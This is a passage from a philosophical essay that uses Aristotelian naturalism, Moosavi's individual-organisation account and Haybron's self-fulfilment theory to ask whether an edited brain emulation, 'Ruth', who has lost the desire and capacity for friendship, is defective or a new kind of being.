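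Lott describes a case closer to Ruth's. Someone refuses to cooperate with an evil regime and spends years in solitary confinement as a result. Her choice is admirable, but her life goes badly, because many of the good human ways of listening, speaking and feeling are possible only in personal relationships. The edited Ruth lacks much the same things but, unlike the prisoner, does not mind. A hedonist would say that only this difference matters. Foot and Lott can say that minding makes the prisoner's life worse still, but that the lack of relationships is bad for both women.

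A defender of the edit might make a better case by comparing Ruth to a worker bee. Levy points out that drones have no sting and are not defective for lacking one, because stinging is the workers' job. Worker honeybees are typically sterile, and Lott sees no need to think that this is bad for them, since it is part of how honeybees live. But sterile workers have a place in the natural history of the honeybee, while the natural history of human beings includes no caste of bookkeepers who live without friends. The company doesn't add one by editing Ruth, although it might by making a thousand copies of her.

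### What Foot concedes

Foot's standard depends on facts about human beings, and those facts could have been different. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, lists her among the philosophers who say outright that the theory is relative to species. Thompson thinks she must accept a startling consequence, though he says she doesn't make it clear. On her view, there could be an intelligent life form whose members reason well when they look after only themselves, and justice would not be a virtue among them. In his lecture on the human form, he suggests that Foot and her allies should "confess to immoralism about the Martians".

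Foot makes a related concession about human beings when Voorhoeve asks her in the interview what happens to natural goodness as human needs change. She replies that she would be "very permissive". She says different standards might apply where people have changed their environment so that a former defect is now useful, and that it is only natural for the virtues to change along with a way of life. But she adds that people everywhere will still need courage, temperance and wisdom.

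Foot's view leaves room for the idea that editing a mind could change the standard for its flourishing. If she is right, no complete list of virtues or goods holds for every thinking being, so a being with a different life form might not need friends. A defect can also stop being one. Foot mentions foxes that have moved into cities, where speed matters less because they can get food without it.

But she is talking about changes in how a population lives, and she denies that one occasion can change what counts as a defect. She says a lack of fierceness might be useful to a predator in a zoo but may still be a defect, since few predators live in zoos and a zoo is not their natural habitat. Ruth is in much the same position. Having no wish for friends suits her to the place where the company keeps her, but that isn't enough to make her free of defects.

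If the edit did give Ruth a new life form, somebody would have to work out how that life form lives before judging her by it. Thompson says we have no more insight into what would count as a reason for a Martian than into what would count as good Martian eyesight. The company could not settle this by announcing what its workers are for, because a natural-historical judgment has to be true whether or not anyone makes it.

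Levy doubts that Foot can distinguish changing a way of life from merely having an unusual one. Coyotes live in Yellowstone, on ranches and in Los Angeles, and they survive in different ways. The Yellowstone coyotes had to change their habits when wolves returned to the park. A single standard for all coyotes would make hundreds of thousands of thriving ones defective. But if each population has its own standard, Levy sees no principled reason why a single family in an odd niche shouldn't have one too. Foot told Voorhoeve that it doesn't matter exactly where this way of judging starts to apply less well. That seems reasonable for foxes, because little depends on the answer. It is less satisfying for Ruth, because the answer may determine whether she is a damaged human or one of a new group with its own standard.

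### A creature with no life form

An editor might go further than Levy's coyote family and say that Ruth is now the only member of her own life form. Thompson would reject this because he thinks describing anything as alive depends on knowing about its life form. An amoeba reproduces when it divides, but when a cell in your hand divides in a physically very similar way, you are only growing or repairing yourself. To tell which is happening, you have to know about the life form, and you can't learn that by looking at the dividing cell.

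Thompson applies this to a creature that forms by accident in a swamp, a case Moosavi takes from Thompson's 2008 book *Life and Action*. The creature matches Thompson molecule for molecule, but it has no parents and no connection to human beings or any other living things. Thompson denies that it has the human life form, or any life form at all. The part that looks like his left arm might be an arm or a horribly deformed wing, and nothing settles which. If he is right, there is no standard by which the creature could be sound or defective.

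He is slightly more cautious in his lecture. In a note, he says he isn't sure a life form must have more than one bearer, and he grants that a theological theory might allow an exception. But he knows of no way for a life form to exist in nature without something like reproduction, and he rules out a life form that could only ever belong to one individual.

So making Ruth unlike everyone else does not give her a standard of her own. Either she is still human and defective, or the edit has left her with no life form. Thompson also holds that thought and pain can't occur in a "rogue individual" whose life form does not include them, just as long division can't occur in somebody who has never learned a method of calculation. By that reasoning, Ruth could not think about her ledgers if she had no life form. Many people will find it easier to believe that the swamp creature thinks than that Thompson's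 argument is sound.

Ruth has a connection to human beings that the swamp creature lacks, because the company made her from a scan of a human brain. On Thompson's view, that connection matters more than any resemblance. He imagines "twin humans" who evolved separately on another planet and are exactly like us, and he counts them as a different life form. Likeness to a human mind would therefore not be enough to make an emulation human, and it is an open question whether a scan is the right sort of connection. Moosavi thinks it is a mistake to look outside the individual at all, and proposes judging an organism by its own organisation.

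## Judging an individual by how it is itself organised

Moosavi's main evidence against species standards is a goat that the morphologist E. J. Slijper described in 1942. It had no working front legs, so it hopped on its hind legs, and Moosavi calls it Hopper. It died at age one in an accident unrelated to its condition.

Slijper dissected the goat, and *Phenotypic Accommodation* (West-Eberhard, 2005) lists what he found. The bones of the hind legs had changed, and the pelvis had grown unusually long at the back. A set of long, flat tendons, new in this goat, anchored a thickened strip of buttock muscle to the bone. The chest was compressed like a kangaroo's, and the breastbone was wide like an orangutan's. The goat hopped because it couldn't walk, and its growing body adjusted to the hopping without a series of mutations.

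By Foot and Thompson's standard, Hopper is defective, because goats have four legs and use them to walk and find food. Moosavi doubts this, since Hopper seems to have managed well. She adds that the standard gives the wrong result for the rest of the body. A swayed back and a flattened ribcage would probably be defects in an ordinary goat, but Hopper needed both to stay upright, so a straight back, though closer to the standard for goats, would presumably have made Hopper fall over.

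One reply Moosavi considers is that hopping is slower than running on four legs. This doesn't defend the species standard, which doesn't measure speed and would count Hopper as defective even if Hopper kept up with the herd. It also isn't obvious that being slower than other goats is a defect, unless the slowness is disabling, since we don't consider goats defective for being slower than cheetahs.

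The defender could instead weaken the rule to "goats have at least two legs". Hopper meets that rule, but so does a goat that has lost two legs in an accident and can't get up.

A more promising reply is that Hopper belongs to a sub-kind, the bipedal goats, with its own natural history, since many species come in more than one form. But a natural history describes a pattern among the members of a kind, and there was only one Hopper. If one animal were enough to establish a sub-kind, the tiger that a hunter spares because of its face could establish a sub-kind of cute-faced tigers. The defender might wait to see whether more bipedal goats appear, but it would be strange if the soundness of Hopper's body depended on later goats.

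Thompson could also accept the verdict and say that Hopper was a defective goat that coped remarkably well, and that people who call it sound are admiring how it coped. This is a fair reply about the legs, but it is less convincing about the swayed back, which was part of how Hopper coped.

### An account without the species

Moosavi still needs to distinguish traits that belong to an animal's way of living from traits that help it by luck. She borrows an idea from the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh, which she illustrates with two trips to a market. On the first, you notice sweet lemons as you walk past the stalls and buy some. On the second, you go there to get them. You buy lemons both times, but only on the second trip would you have adjusted your plans to get them. You would have driven if you had been short of time, and gone to a different shop if that was where the lemons were sold.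 This pattern makes it true that you went *in order to* buy lemons, and it would still be true if the lemons had sold out. The pattern doesn't require a mind, since the system that regulates body temperature works in the same way.

A tendency of this sort isn't enough to set a standard. A marble in a bowl tends to roll back to the bottom, but a marble that you hold against the side is not defective, because nothing good depends on its reaching the bottom. So Moosavi starts from the assumption that some things, such as survival, are good for an organism, and uses its tendencies to work out what else is. On her account, a trait is good for an individual if it meets two conditions:

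1. **It fits in among the individual's other goods.** If the individual had the trait, the trait would serve another of its goods, and some further good would serve the trait. In both cases the contribution has to be persistent, flexible or both across a range of circumstances.
2. **The explanation stays inside the individual.** What the trait is for does not depend on what is good for anyone else.

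A tiger's night vision meets both conditions. It helps the tiger catch prey on many nights, and other parts of the tiger, such as a reflective layer behind the retina, help produce it. The markings that charmed the hunter fail the first condition, because they helped only once and nothing in the tiger works towards producing them. A car's carburettor fails the second, because moving the car is worthwhile only to people who want to get somewhere.

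The "if" in the first condition allows something to count as a good for an individual even when a defect prevents the individual from having it. An injured tiger can't run, but running would help it hunt if it could, and its legs are still organised for running. So running is one of its goods, and the tiger lacks it. Wings might also be useful to a tiger, but nothing in its body works towards flight, so a tiger without wings isn't missing one of its goods.

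On this account, Hopper differs from a goat that has merely lost two legs. The injured goat has ordinary hind limbs and a straight spine, and it can't hop. It has a defect because its body still works towards walking on four legs. Hopper's body works towards moving on two, so having four legs is not one of its goods.

This contrast may be less sharp than Moosavi suggests. She writes that Hopper was born without forelimbs, but West-Eberhard says that the front legs were present but paralysed. If West-Eberhard is right, parts of a four-legged system probably survived in Hopper alongside the new two-legged one. Moosavi doesn't say how much of a system has to survive for its goal to remain one of the animal's goods, and the same problem comes up with Ruth.

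### What the edits leave in Ruth

Moosavi mostly discusses bodies, though she suggests that human virtues might support each other in the way the account requires. Applying the account to an edited mind is an inference from what she says about goats and tigers.

Suppose Ruth had a friend again after the desire edit. The friendship would serve other goods of hers, such as enjoyment and having someone to turn to. Her sense of humour and her ability to tell when Miriam is upset would serve the friendship. These abilities are flexible too, since she would joke with Miriam and be gentler with a shy stranger. The edit has removed one important part of the system, since Ruth would no longer phone Miriam if she stopped coming. But much of the rest still tends towards friendship. So Ruth is like the tiger that can't run, and her lack of friends is a defect.

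The capacity edit may go further than that. Moosavi says in a note that night vision would not be a natural good in a tiger missing every part of the visual system that contributes distinctively to night vision. By the same reasoning, if nothing in Ruth tends towards friendship any longer, friendship is not one of her goods, and lacking it is not a defect in her. Ruth still has a memory and can hold a conversation, but neither is distinctively for friendship, since other activities, such as bookkeeping, also need them.

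The judgement then depends on how thorough the edit is. Suppose the engineers overlooked something, and Ruth gets restless on the evenings when her choir used to meet and feels better if a client calls and chats. That restlessness would be a remnant of the old system, and on Moosavi's account it would be a reason to think company is still good for her.

Moosavi distinguishes what caused a trait from what the trait is for, so Ruth's delight in bookkeeping can meet the second condition even though the company installed it for profit. People may breed an animal to serve their own interests, and its parts can still serve the animal. Ruth's delight keeps her attention on the ledgers, and working through them gives her more delight. If enjoyment is good for her, an explanation of what the delight is for need not mention the company. Even her indifference to people might be good for her, as the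 swayed back was for Hopper, if it protected her concentration and the rest of her mind worked to maintain the indifference.

A worker in the copied line has the same organisation as Ruth after the capacity edit, so this account gives both the same verdict. The account does not depend on origins, so it can also give Thompson's swamp creature a standard.

### Deafness and difference

There is a good reason to want a standard that can vary between human beings. Moosavi describes someone who has been deaf from birth, is happy to be deaf, and has a signed language as a first language. "Humans have a sense of hearing" is quite plausibly part of our natural history, so this person has a defect on Foot and Thompson's account. Moosavi judges the person by how their own life is organised, and it is at least possible in principle that deafness is no defect in that life.

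She connects this with Elizabeth Barnes's view that disability is a "mere difference", something that does not by itself make a person worse off. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* (2016), Barnes complains that critics make the view more extreme than it is. She accepts that disability brings disadvantages, some of which would remain in a society without prejudice. Her own limited mobility, for example, would put her at a disadvantage in running or lifting anywhere. But she denies that having fewer abilities systematically means having less well-being. Nobody assumes that Michael Phelps is better off than the rest of us because he has more physical ability.

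Barnes also points out that people have often wrongly dismissed what marginalised groups say about their own lives, as they did with gay people in the 1950s. There is evidence that non-disabled people are bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are. So she thinks we need very good reasons, not just a feeling that their view is counterintuitive, to conclude that disabled people are mistaken about their own lives.

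*What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* interprets the view of Moosavi's opponents as the claim that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one. Because this claim is about likelihood, they can accept her example of a contented deaf person without giving up their view.

Moosavi's account may not fully support Barnes's view, though. Many deaf people have a working auditory nerve, which is why cochlear implants can help them. That nerve seems to be part of a system that still tends towards hearing, so the account might imply that they have a defect and that somebody born without the nerve does not. It would be odd if the distinction between a defect and a mere difference depended on whether someone has the nerve. Moosavi could reply that social life is part of how a person is organised, and that a life built around signing may not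 need hearing. But she would have to explain how much a social arrangement can outweigh an intact nerve.

Barnes's argument gives only limited support to a defender of the edit who says that Ruth, too, is merely different. It concerns disability, and it relies on what people report about lives that others have misjudged. Ruth would also report that she is content, but a company instilled that contentment and profits from it. Although she may well be right about how she feels, her report is weaker evidence that she is missing nothing.

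### When a more thorough edit leaves less defect

If the company did a careless job and left Ruth with half a capacity for friendship, she would have a defect by Moosavi's account. The engineers could eliminate the defect by restoring what they removed or by removing the rest. Removing the rest would probably be cheaper, and by that account it would leave Ruth with nothing wrong with her. Kraut's theory had a similar problem when it judged people only by their present powers.

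This looks bad for the account, and the case of Hopper doesn't help. Hopper seems sound because it could still get around and find food as other goats do, though by a different method, whereas Ruth has not found another way to have friends. She is better compared to the tiger with no trace of night vision, and the intuition that the individual is sound is much weaker there. A tiger that blunders about in the dark naturally seems to have something wrong with it, even if the relevant parts are completely missing.

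Moosavi can explain part of that intuition. The tiger has no defect of night vision, but it still needs food, which is another of its goods, and it may go hungry if it can't hunt at night. Ruth may be in the same position. If the company started running her for twenty hours a day, a friend outside the company might notice and object. If survival and peace of mind are still good for Ruth, then losing her friends can damage them even though friendship itself is no longer one of her goods. To avoid this result, the company would have to remove those goods as well, and it is hard to see how it could stop survival from being good for her.

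Moosavi offers a theory of natural goodness, and says only that the concept may help to explain welfare. Someone who accepts the theory can therefore find no defect in Ruth and still think that her life has much less in it than before.

The remaining part of the intuition may be about the act of editing. Barnes draws a similar distinction in *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* (2014), where she replies to the well-known objection that if disability were a mere difference, causing it would not be wrong. She answers that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled is not. *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong* identifies two explanations in her work for why causing disability is wrong, the burdens of the transition and a principle against interfering with other people, and argues that they fail in several cases.

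The objection to the capacity edit rests almost entirely on the second ground, interference without consent. Somebody who loses her hearing as an adult may have to learn a new language and rebuild her working life, whereas Ruth has nothing to relearn and wakes up cheerful. But agreeing to a scan doesn't imply consent to an edit. If Ruth didn't consent to losing Miriam, the company has interfered with her about as deeply as anyone could, and this objection holds even if the edit leaves no defect.

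If Moosavi's account is only meant to find defects in an individual as it now is, the result about thorough edits does not refute it. But then the company can't defend the edit by pointing out that Ruth has no defects. The copied line is a more serious test, because neither of Barnes's grounds applies to a worker that has never been any different. Anyone who thinks these workers live badly because they have no friends needs a standard that does not come from their present organisation.

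The view could be repaired by saying that a standard changes only when the organism reorganises itself. West-Eberhard stresses that the goat's new form came from capacities it already had, whereas Ruth's came from an engineer. On the amended view, friendship would remain one of Ruth's goods after the capacity edit, unless her mind later reorganised itself around the loss, as Hopper's body did. But Moosavi could accept the amendment only by making the standard depend on history again. A newly started worker in the copied line hasn't reorganised itself either, so Moosavi would have to decide whether it inherits Ruth's standard or starts with a new one.

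### Haybron on emotional nature

Daniel Haybron also judges individuals by their own makeup, but he focuses on their emotions. In *Well-Being and Virtue* (2007), he sets out a view he calls internalism, on which what counts towards my well-being depends on what I am like, not on what any other individual or group is like. Aristotelian theories conflict with internalism when they make friendship good for me mainly because human beings characteristically have friends. Haybron admits that this reliance on what is characteristic of humans is also part of their appeal, since blindness can seem a great loss whatever the blind person wants.

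His own theory, in *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing* (2008), is that well-being consists in fulfilling one's nature, and specifically one's self. Authentic happiness is an important part of this. By happiness he means a person's deeper emotional condition, which includes emotions, moods and the tendency to fall into certain moods, but not superficial pleasures. Visak and Balcombe (2013), in *The Applicability of the Self-Fulfillment Account of Welfare to Nonhuman Animals*, explain that someone's emotional nature is a disposition to be happy in some circumstances and not in others. They say his theory also includes success in the projects that make up a person's identity and, more tentatively, things like health and vitality.

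A person's emotional nature need not match her desires, so Haybron can criticise the desire edit without mentioning the human species. If Ruth would be happier with Miriam in her life, she is missing something, whether or not she wants it. This criticism depends on how Ruth would feel, whereas Moosavi finds a defect as long as enough of her mind still tends towards friendship. For Haybron, the unused ability would presumably matter less if the ledgers already made her deeply happy. He also doesn't object to people using less of their talent. He discusses Wayne Sumner's example of a gifted but miserable philosopher who leaves the profession for an easygoing life and is much happier. Haybron thinks the philosopher is better off, even though he exercises fewer of his abilities.

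That example supports the edited Ruth less than it might seem to, because the philosopher changed his life to suit his nature, while the company changed Ruth's nature to suit a job. After the capacity edit, bookkeeping may fulfil her emotional nature very well. Her happiness may still fail Haybron's requirement of authenticity, depending on whether it has to express the self she had before the edit or the one she has now.

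Visak and Balcombe reach much the same conclusion about thorough changes as Moosavi. They want Haybron's theory to cover babies and animals, so they propose leaving out any aspect of the self that doesn't apply to the individual. On this reading, they note, losing the potential for one aspect of self-fulfilment is not in itself harmful, because the individual's welfare now depends on the aspects that remain. The exception is a change so great that the original individual no longer exists and so loses all its future welfare. An engineer who keeps deleting could therefore first leave Ruth with a gap in her life, then leave her with none, and finally end her life and start somebody else's.

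## Whether edited emulations could be a new kind of being

The verdict that Ruth is a damaged human depends on her still being human after the scan. If she wasn't, Foot and Thompson can't judge her by the human standard, and the scan changed her kind before the company made any edit. So it makes sense to start with an unedited emulation.

### Whether an unedited emulation is human

On her first morning as an emulation, Ruth remembers her mother's kitchen, worries about a client's tax return and wants to ring Miriam. Her mental life continues from a human one without a gap she can notice.

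A follower of Wittgenstein could build an argument on this. Wittgenstein thought that words such as "hope" and "pain" get their meaning from patterns of human activity, which he called forms of life. Suppose half the people in history had silicon in their heads instead of brains, they married and worked alongside everyone else, and nobody found out until last year. The words "human" and "hope" would have developed in that world for whatever the two groups shared, so the discovery would give neither group a good reason to say the other wasn't human. Our own words also developed among people who knew almost nothing about brains. If the argument works, a machine could share the human form of life whether or not it counts as alive.

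This standard is hard for an emulation to meet. The people with silicon heads sweat, sleep, get drunk and go through puberty, and they think no faster than anyone else. An emulation that works in a virtual office at ten times normal speed doesn't live among people the way they do. Wittgenstein also thought that surroundings matter. He doubted that a dog that learned to howl when nothing hurt would really be pretending, because the rest of a dog's life has no place for pretending. In the same way, Ruth's "see you on Saturday" might no longer express a plan if the company never lets her have a Saturday.

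Wittgenstein's form of life also differs from Thompson's life form. A form of life is a pattern of activity that anything could in principle take up, whereas a life form is a kind of organism, and Thompson denies that even exactly resembling an organism is enough to share its life form. The argument might therefore show that Ruth hopes and worries as people do without showing that Foot's standard applies to her.

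The case against her being human is that she doesn't digest anything, didn't grow and has no parents. *AI Will Seem to Be Alive*, in The New Atlantis, applies an Aristotelian version of this objection to AI systems and robots. Living forms keep themselves going, grow and reproduce, while a chair or a self-driving car has only the function its makers gave it. Asking how to help a program thrive may make no more sense than asking how to help a deposit of iron ore thrive. But the essay allows that an artefact might become alive. Its example is a colony of robots in the asteroid belt that builds further colonies from local materials and adapts in ways its programmers never expected. Such a colony might thrive or fail to thrive, as an ant colony can, but an emulation on a company's computer doesn't reproduce or adapt in this way.

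Thompson, in *The Representation of Life*, doubts that a checklist can settle what is alive. He goes through the "signs of life" in a biology textbook and argues that they either fit too much or assume what they should explain. Asphalt, for example, takes in energy from sunlight and turns it into heat, and a rubbish heap grows. He thinks a maple coming into leaf in spring differs from a pond thawing because the maple's response belongs to a life-process, but that is close to saying that the maple is alive. So Ruth's lack of a metabolism doesn't settle whether she is alive. Thompson's reasoning doesn't do much to show that she is, though, because nothing that happens in her is a life-process unless she has a life form, and whether she has one is the point in dispute.

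Ruth's certainty that she is human doesn't settle the question either. Thompson argues that the concept "human" works rather like "I", since it refers to the life form of whoever is thinking. A Martian who used the same concept would be thinking about Martians. If Thompson is right, and Ruth has any life form at all, her thought "I'm human" is true, but it doesn't follow that she shares a life form with Miriam.

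Korsgaard's conditions are easier for an emulation to meet. In *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, she holds that what is good for a creature is relative to its nature. In *Fellow Creatures*, she remarks that a conscious machine would be an animal by her definition if its good and bad experiences guided it to pursue its own functional good. A thing's functional good is whatever keeps it working well, such as the tar that keeps a boat watertight. So an emulation might have a good of its own without having cells or parents.

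It isn't clear that Ruth meets the condition. In a person, hunger leads to eating, which keeps the person alive. If Ruth's simulated stomach has no effect on whether the computer runs, she could go a year without eating and keep running. She keeps running because the company pays for the electricity, and on her first morning hardly any of her feelings have to do with that. The edited Ruth may fit the definition better, since her delight in bookkeeping leads her to do the work that keeps the company paying. But even if she is an animal in Korsgaard's sense, she might not be a human animal.

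If Ruth is human, she has lost her lungs, heart and teeth, and losing a choir seems trivial by comparison. Yet few people would call her the most badly injured human in history on that first morning. Anyone who applies the human standard to her therefore has to explain what it implies about her body.

A defender could say that simulated lungs are good enough, or that only the part of the standard about minds applies to an emulation. The second reply seems more plausible, but some of the reasons people need friends then no longer apply. People need someone to nurse them when they are ill and to help with their children, and an emulation needs neither. She would still want conversation, and somebody to tell her when she was being unfair. So an unedited emulation is probably human enough for much of what Foot says about friendship to apply to her, though with weaker support than it has for other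 people.

### Descent, organisation and way of life

If Ruth starts out human, at least in mind, an edit might still turn her into something else. Biologists disagree about what puts an organism in one kind rather than another. Brigandt's *Biological Species* cites a recent count of twenty-eight conceptions of a species. For Ruth's case, the most important division is between those who think a species is a lineage and those who think it is a cluster of traits.

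On the lineage view, which Brigandt describes as dominant among biologists, an organism belongs to a species by descent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* compares this to a family, where a boy's best friend isn't a relative even if he looks exactly like him. On this view there is no trait that every human must have, so a child born without any capacity for reason or social life is still human.

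Richard Boyd developed the most influential version of the trait view. In his account, a species is a set of properties that tend to occur together because something, such as interbreeding or a shared pattern of development, keeps them together. No single property is essential, so a dog with three legs is still a dog, even though dogs tend to have four. The argument between the two camps goes back to the 1970s, and Xu and Lei (2025) have taken it up again in *Species individualism*.

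Thompson's natural histories suggest another test, which is whether there is a way of life that many individuals share. The three versions of Ruth do differently on each test:

| Version | Descent | Present organisation | Shared way of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire edit | Unchanged | Human, with one wish missing | No new pattern, only one unusual life |
| Capacity edit | Unchanged | Human, with a wish and an ability missing | No new pattern, only one unusual life |
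| Copied line | Possibly a new branch | The same as after the capacity edit | The same pattern in every worker |

On the descent test, an edit makes no difference, because nothing the company does to Ruth on Tuesday changes where she came from on Monday. It is harder to say whether a scan counts as descent at all. Philosophers have discussed a similar question about reviving extinct species. An animal made from preserved DNA to be just like a woolly mammoth would be a mammoth on the trait view. On the lineage view, Brigandt explains, it would need a reproductive link to the old mammoths, and it is unclear whether putting a nucleus into another animal's egg provides one. A brain scan looks like a weaker link, since no living material passes from the woman to the emulation.

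If copying does count as descent, the copied line might be a new branch. By one strict convention, when a lineage splits, the old species ceases to exist and both branches are new species. So if the workers split off from humanity, Miriam would also become a member of a new species. It would be absurd to conclude that what is good for her had changed, so her species in this sense can't be what sets the standard for her flourishing.

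Brigandt also describes the work of Maria Kronfeldner, who gives separate accounts of what makes someone a member of the human species, what humans are like, and why they are like that. She rejects any account on which some human traits are normal and departures from them inferior, but Foot needs roughly that kind of account. Foot's best reply is probably Thompson's, that a life form is a thinner notion than a biologist's species. If that is right, though, a biologist's verdict on the copied line would not settle which standard applies to it.

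The trait view makes it hard for a single edit to change Ruth's kind. Losing one ability is far from enough to take her out of the human cluster, because she still talks, remembers, plans and gets irritated by untidy receipts. Christopher Austin, another philosopher whom Brigandt discusses, identifies a species by the range of ways its members could develop in different circumstances. The desire edit may hardly narrow Ruth's range, since a year in a choir might well bring the wish back. The capacity edit narrows it a good deal, because no surroundings would now lead her to enjoy a friend, but it doesn't let her develop in any new direction.

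Korsgaard, writing about reason, has a related argument against the idea that taking something away can make a new kind of being. A dog makes its choices in a different way from a human being, and its parts work together to support that, so it isn't just a human being without reason. By the same argument, Ruth would count as a sound creature of another kind only if she worked differently throughout. Someone who has lost friendship, and has nothing else that does the same job, looks more like a human being with something missing.

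Only the copied line has a shared way of life. If there were just one Ruth after the capacity edit, an observer couldn't tell whether her indifference to Miriam was characteristic of beings like her or something that had gone wrong with her. Thompson's jellyfish expert had the same difficulty with the first specimen and resolved it only by finding more, whereas the company could produce a million more Ruths by the end of the week.

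### A million copies of one mind

The workers could be members of a kind even though they all come from one template. Asexual reproduction is the most common form of reproduction on Earth, and many plants, insects and bacteria reproduce this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious objection to defining species by interbreeding, because most organisms would then not belong to any species.

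Copies of a template are much weaker evidence than a reef full of jellyfish, though. Suppose the engineers accidentally damaged Ruth's ability to recognise sarcasm during the capacity edit. Every worker would have the same fault, and someone who studied all million of them might conclude that "the bookkeeper does not understand sarcasm" belongs in their natural history, when it is an accident that happened once and was copied. The workers are separate cases only in what happens to them after copying, since some get dishonest clients and others get no clients at all. By comparing them, an observer could learn how a mind like this copes with different circumstances, but not whether it was sound to begin with.

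A defender of the line might point out that new species also begin with copying errors, in the form of mutations. But a trait isn't characteristic of a kind just because it is common, as Foot's blue tit showed. If the workers' other traits came to depend on their indifference to friendship, that would be a better reason to call that indifference characteristic than the number of workers who share it.

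A worker's standard should not depend on the size of the line, just as Hopper's soundness should not depend on later goats. Thompson compares a life form to a language, which he distinguishes from the community that speaks it. The last speaker of a language can still make a grammatical mistake. Similarly, if a worker is living badly, it is hard to believe that the company could fix this by starting another copy on the next machine.

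Biologists accept that an animal's species can depend on what happens to others. In one of Brigandt's examples, Tony the Tiger belongs to a population that split off from a larger one and lost the ability to breed with it. If the rest of his group had kept that ability, Tony would have belonged to the older species, but what is good for him would presumably have been much the same. Similarly, the Alabama sturgeon is a separate species by one definition and part of a larger species by another. Conservationists care which definition is used because only the separate species is critically endangered, but a sturgeon needs the same river under both definitions.

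How the copies come about may matter more than how many there are. Laboratories keep lines of human cells multiplying in vats. *The Representation of Life* has an example in which a lake in South America happens to provide the same conditions, and identical cells appear and multiply there. Thompson thinks the cells in the lake would be organisms of a new kind, with their own way of reproducing, while the cells in the vat are not organisms at all, even though no test on a sample would reveal the difference.

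The copied line is much more like the vat. The workers don't produce new workers; the company starts them when it has orders to fill, and the line ends when the company loses interest. If Thompson is right about the lake, making more copies brings the workers no closer to having a life form of their own.

That could change if the company went bankrupt and the workers carried on without it, renting their own computers and starting new copies when business was good. They would then have a way of life that kept itself going, as the robots in the asteroid belt do, and there might be truths about how "the bookkeeper" lives. But their new standard might differ from the one the company had in mind. Workers who depended on each other would have to share out clients, trust one another with the accounts, and look after copies that had broken down, so something like loyalty would have a place in their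 way of life. A worker that cared only about its own ledgers might be defective by the line's own standard.

Many people will reject the example of the lake because it makes a cell's status depend on where the cell is. They can still hold that each worker has a standard of flourishing, but that standard would have to come from the worker's own organisation, as Moosavi thinks. The line would then not need to be a kind for its workers to have standards.

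### A hundred small edits

The company could also make the capacity edit gradually. Suppose the engineers remove a hundredth of Ruth's original ability to enjoy other people each night for a hundred nights. After ten nights she is slightly readier to end a call with Miriam. After fifty she finds Miriam pleasant for about half an hour, and after a hundred she doesn't enjoy Miriam's company at all. No single night's edit seems to turn a human being into something else, so it seems she must still be human at the end.

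Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap, because taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't one. The argument proves too much, because the engineers could carry on for ten thousand nights, until only a routine for adding up columns remained, and the routine would still count as human. The same reasoning, starting from the routine and working backwards, would show that Ruth had never been human. Someone who judges kinds by descent can avoid the puzzle, since no edit changes where Ruth came from, but must then accept that the adding routine is a human being in a dreadful state.

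Those who judge kinds by present organisation have three main replies. They might first say that there is a sharp line, so that Ruth stops being human on, for example, the sixty-third night. She would go to bed with a serious defect and wake up without one, and it is hard to see how such a small edit could do that. Moosavi's account suggests a less arbitrary line, the night when the engineers remove the last part of Ruth that works distinctively towards friendship. Even so, her standard would stay the same while she lost ninety-nine hundredths of the ability, then change completely when she lost the last hundredth.

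A vague line is more plausible, and it fits what biologists say about species. David Hull, one of the main defenders of the lineage view, argued that new species nearly always form so slowly that there is no principled point at which one ends and the next begins. Some living species also change gradually across space. In a ring species, each population can breed with its neighbours but not with populations far away on the ring. If Ruth's case is similar, she is clearly human at the start and may be clearly something else if the edits go far enough, but in between there is no fact about which she is.

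During that stretch there may also be no fact about whether Ruth has a natural defect. This is awkward for Foot, but it doesn't help the company much, because the company can claim that Ruth was flourishing as a new kind of being only if the new standard definitely applied to her. She would still have enjoyed less than she used to and seen fewer people.

The remaining possibility is that the standard itself shifts by degrees, so that friendship matters less to how well Ruth is doing as her capacity for it shrinks. This avoids any sudden change, but it brings back the problem that Moosavi's account had with thorough edits. Let *c* be the share of her original capacity that she has left, which falls from 1 to 0 over the hundred nights. Suppose that the weight of friendship in her standard is also *c*, and that she always has as much friendship as she is capable of, so that the amount missing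 is 1 − *c*. Her shortfall is the weight multiplied by the amount missing:

*c* × (1 − *c*)

The shortfall is zero before the first night, rises to a quarter after the fiftieth and falls back to zero after the hundredth. It is 0.09 after both ten nights and ninety. So, as far as friendship goes, Ruth would be doing as well with a tenth of her capacity left as with nine tenths. From the fiftieth night onwards, the engineers would benefit her by continuing.

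A different formula would move the worst point but not remove it. As long as the weight of friendship falls to zero by the end, the shortfall is zero at the start and end of the editing and positive in between, so past some stage more editing always improves her score. To avoid this, friendship would have to keep a good deal of its weight even after Ruth had lost all capacity for it, and her present organisation gives no reason for that.

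## Who sets the standard: makers, judges or the being itself

By the end of those hundred nights, the engineers could raise Ruth's score just by taking more away from her, because they controlled both her mind and the standard for judging it. A student who sets her own exam can always pass it, so we learn little from her mark. If an editor can do the same with minds, every mind the company makes will flourish, and saying that a life flourishes will not be a recommendation of it.

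The company could choose a standard in two ways, though, and the first is more suspicious. It could declare one, for example by printing in a brochure that its workers do well if they reconcile four hundred accounts a day, which changes nothing in the worker. Or it could build a worker that really does thrive on four hundred accounts, because its wants, feelings and abilities all suit the work. Building is harder, and it can fail. The engineers might aim for four hundred and get a worker that enjoys the first fifty and is miserable doing the rest, and changing the brochure wouldn't make it less miserable.

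### What a maker can decide

People set the standards for cars. Kraut's remark about cars and Moosavi's carburettor example both illustrate that a car's parts ultimately serve people and do the car itself no good. Owners can therefore change the standard for a car by wanting something different from it. A museum, for example, might be satisfied with a car that looks right but never starts.

Steve Torrance argued in 2007 that artificial beings are more like the car. Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, traces the argument to the idea that when something gets its function from another's design, the function is not really its own. On this view, Ruth's delight in bookkeeping serves the company's purposes much as the carburettor serves the driver's, and indulging it does not benefit Ruth.

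Petersen replies that parents are outside makers too, and their children still have purposes of their own. This reply is weak because parents start a child's life without designing the child. Petersen's better reply is to suppose that Christian creationism is true. God would then have designed human beings, so by Torrance's reasoning none of us would be persons. Petersen doubts that God designed us, but thinks it would be very odd if our moral standing depended on whether God did. The example is a good argument against the claim that a designed being can't have a good of its own. It doesn't settle whether the designer also gets to decide what that good is, and many religious people believe that God does.

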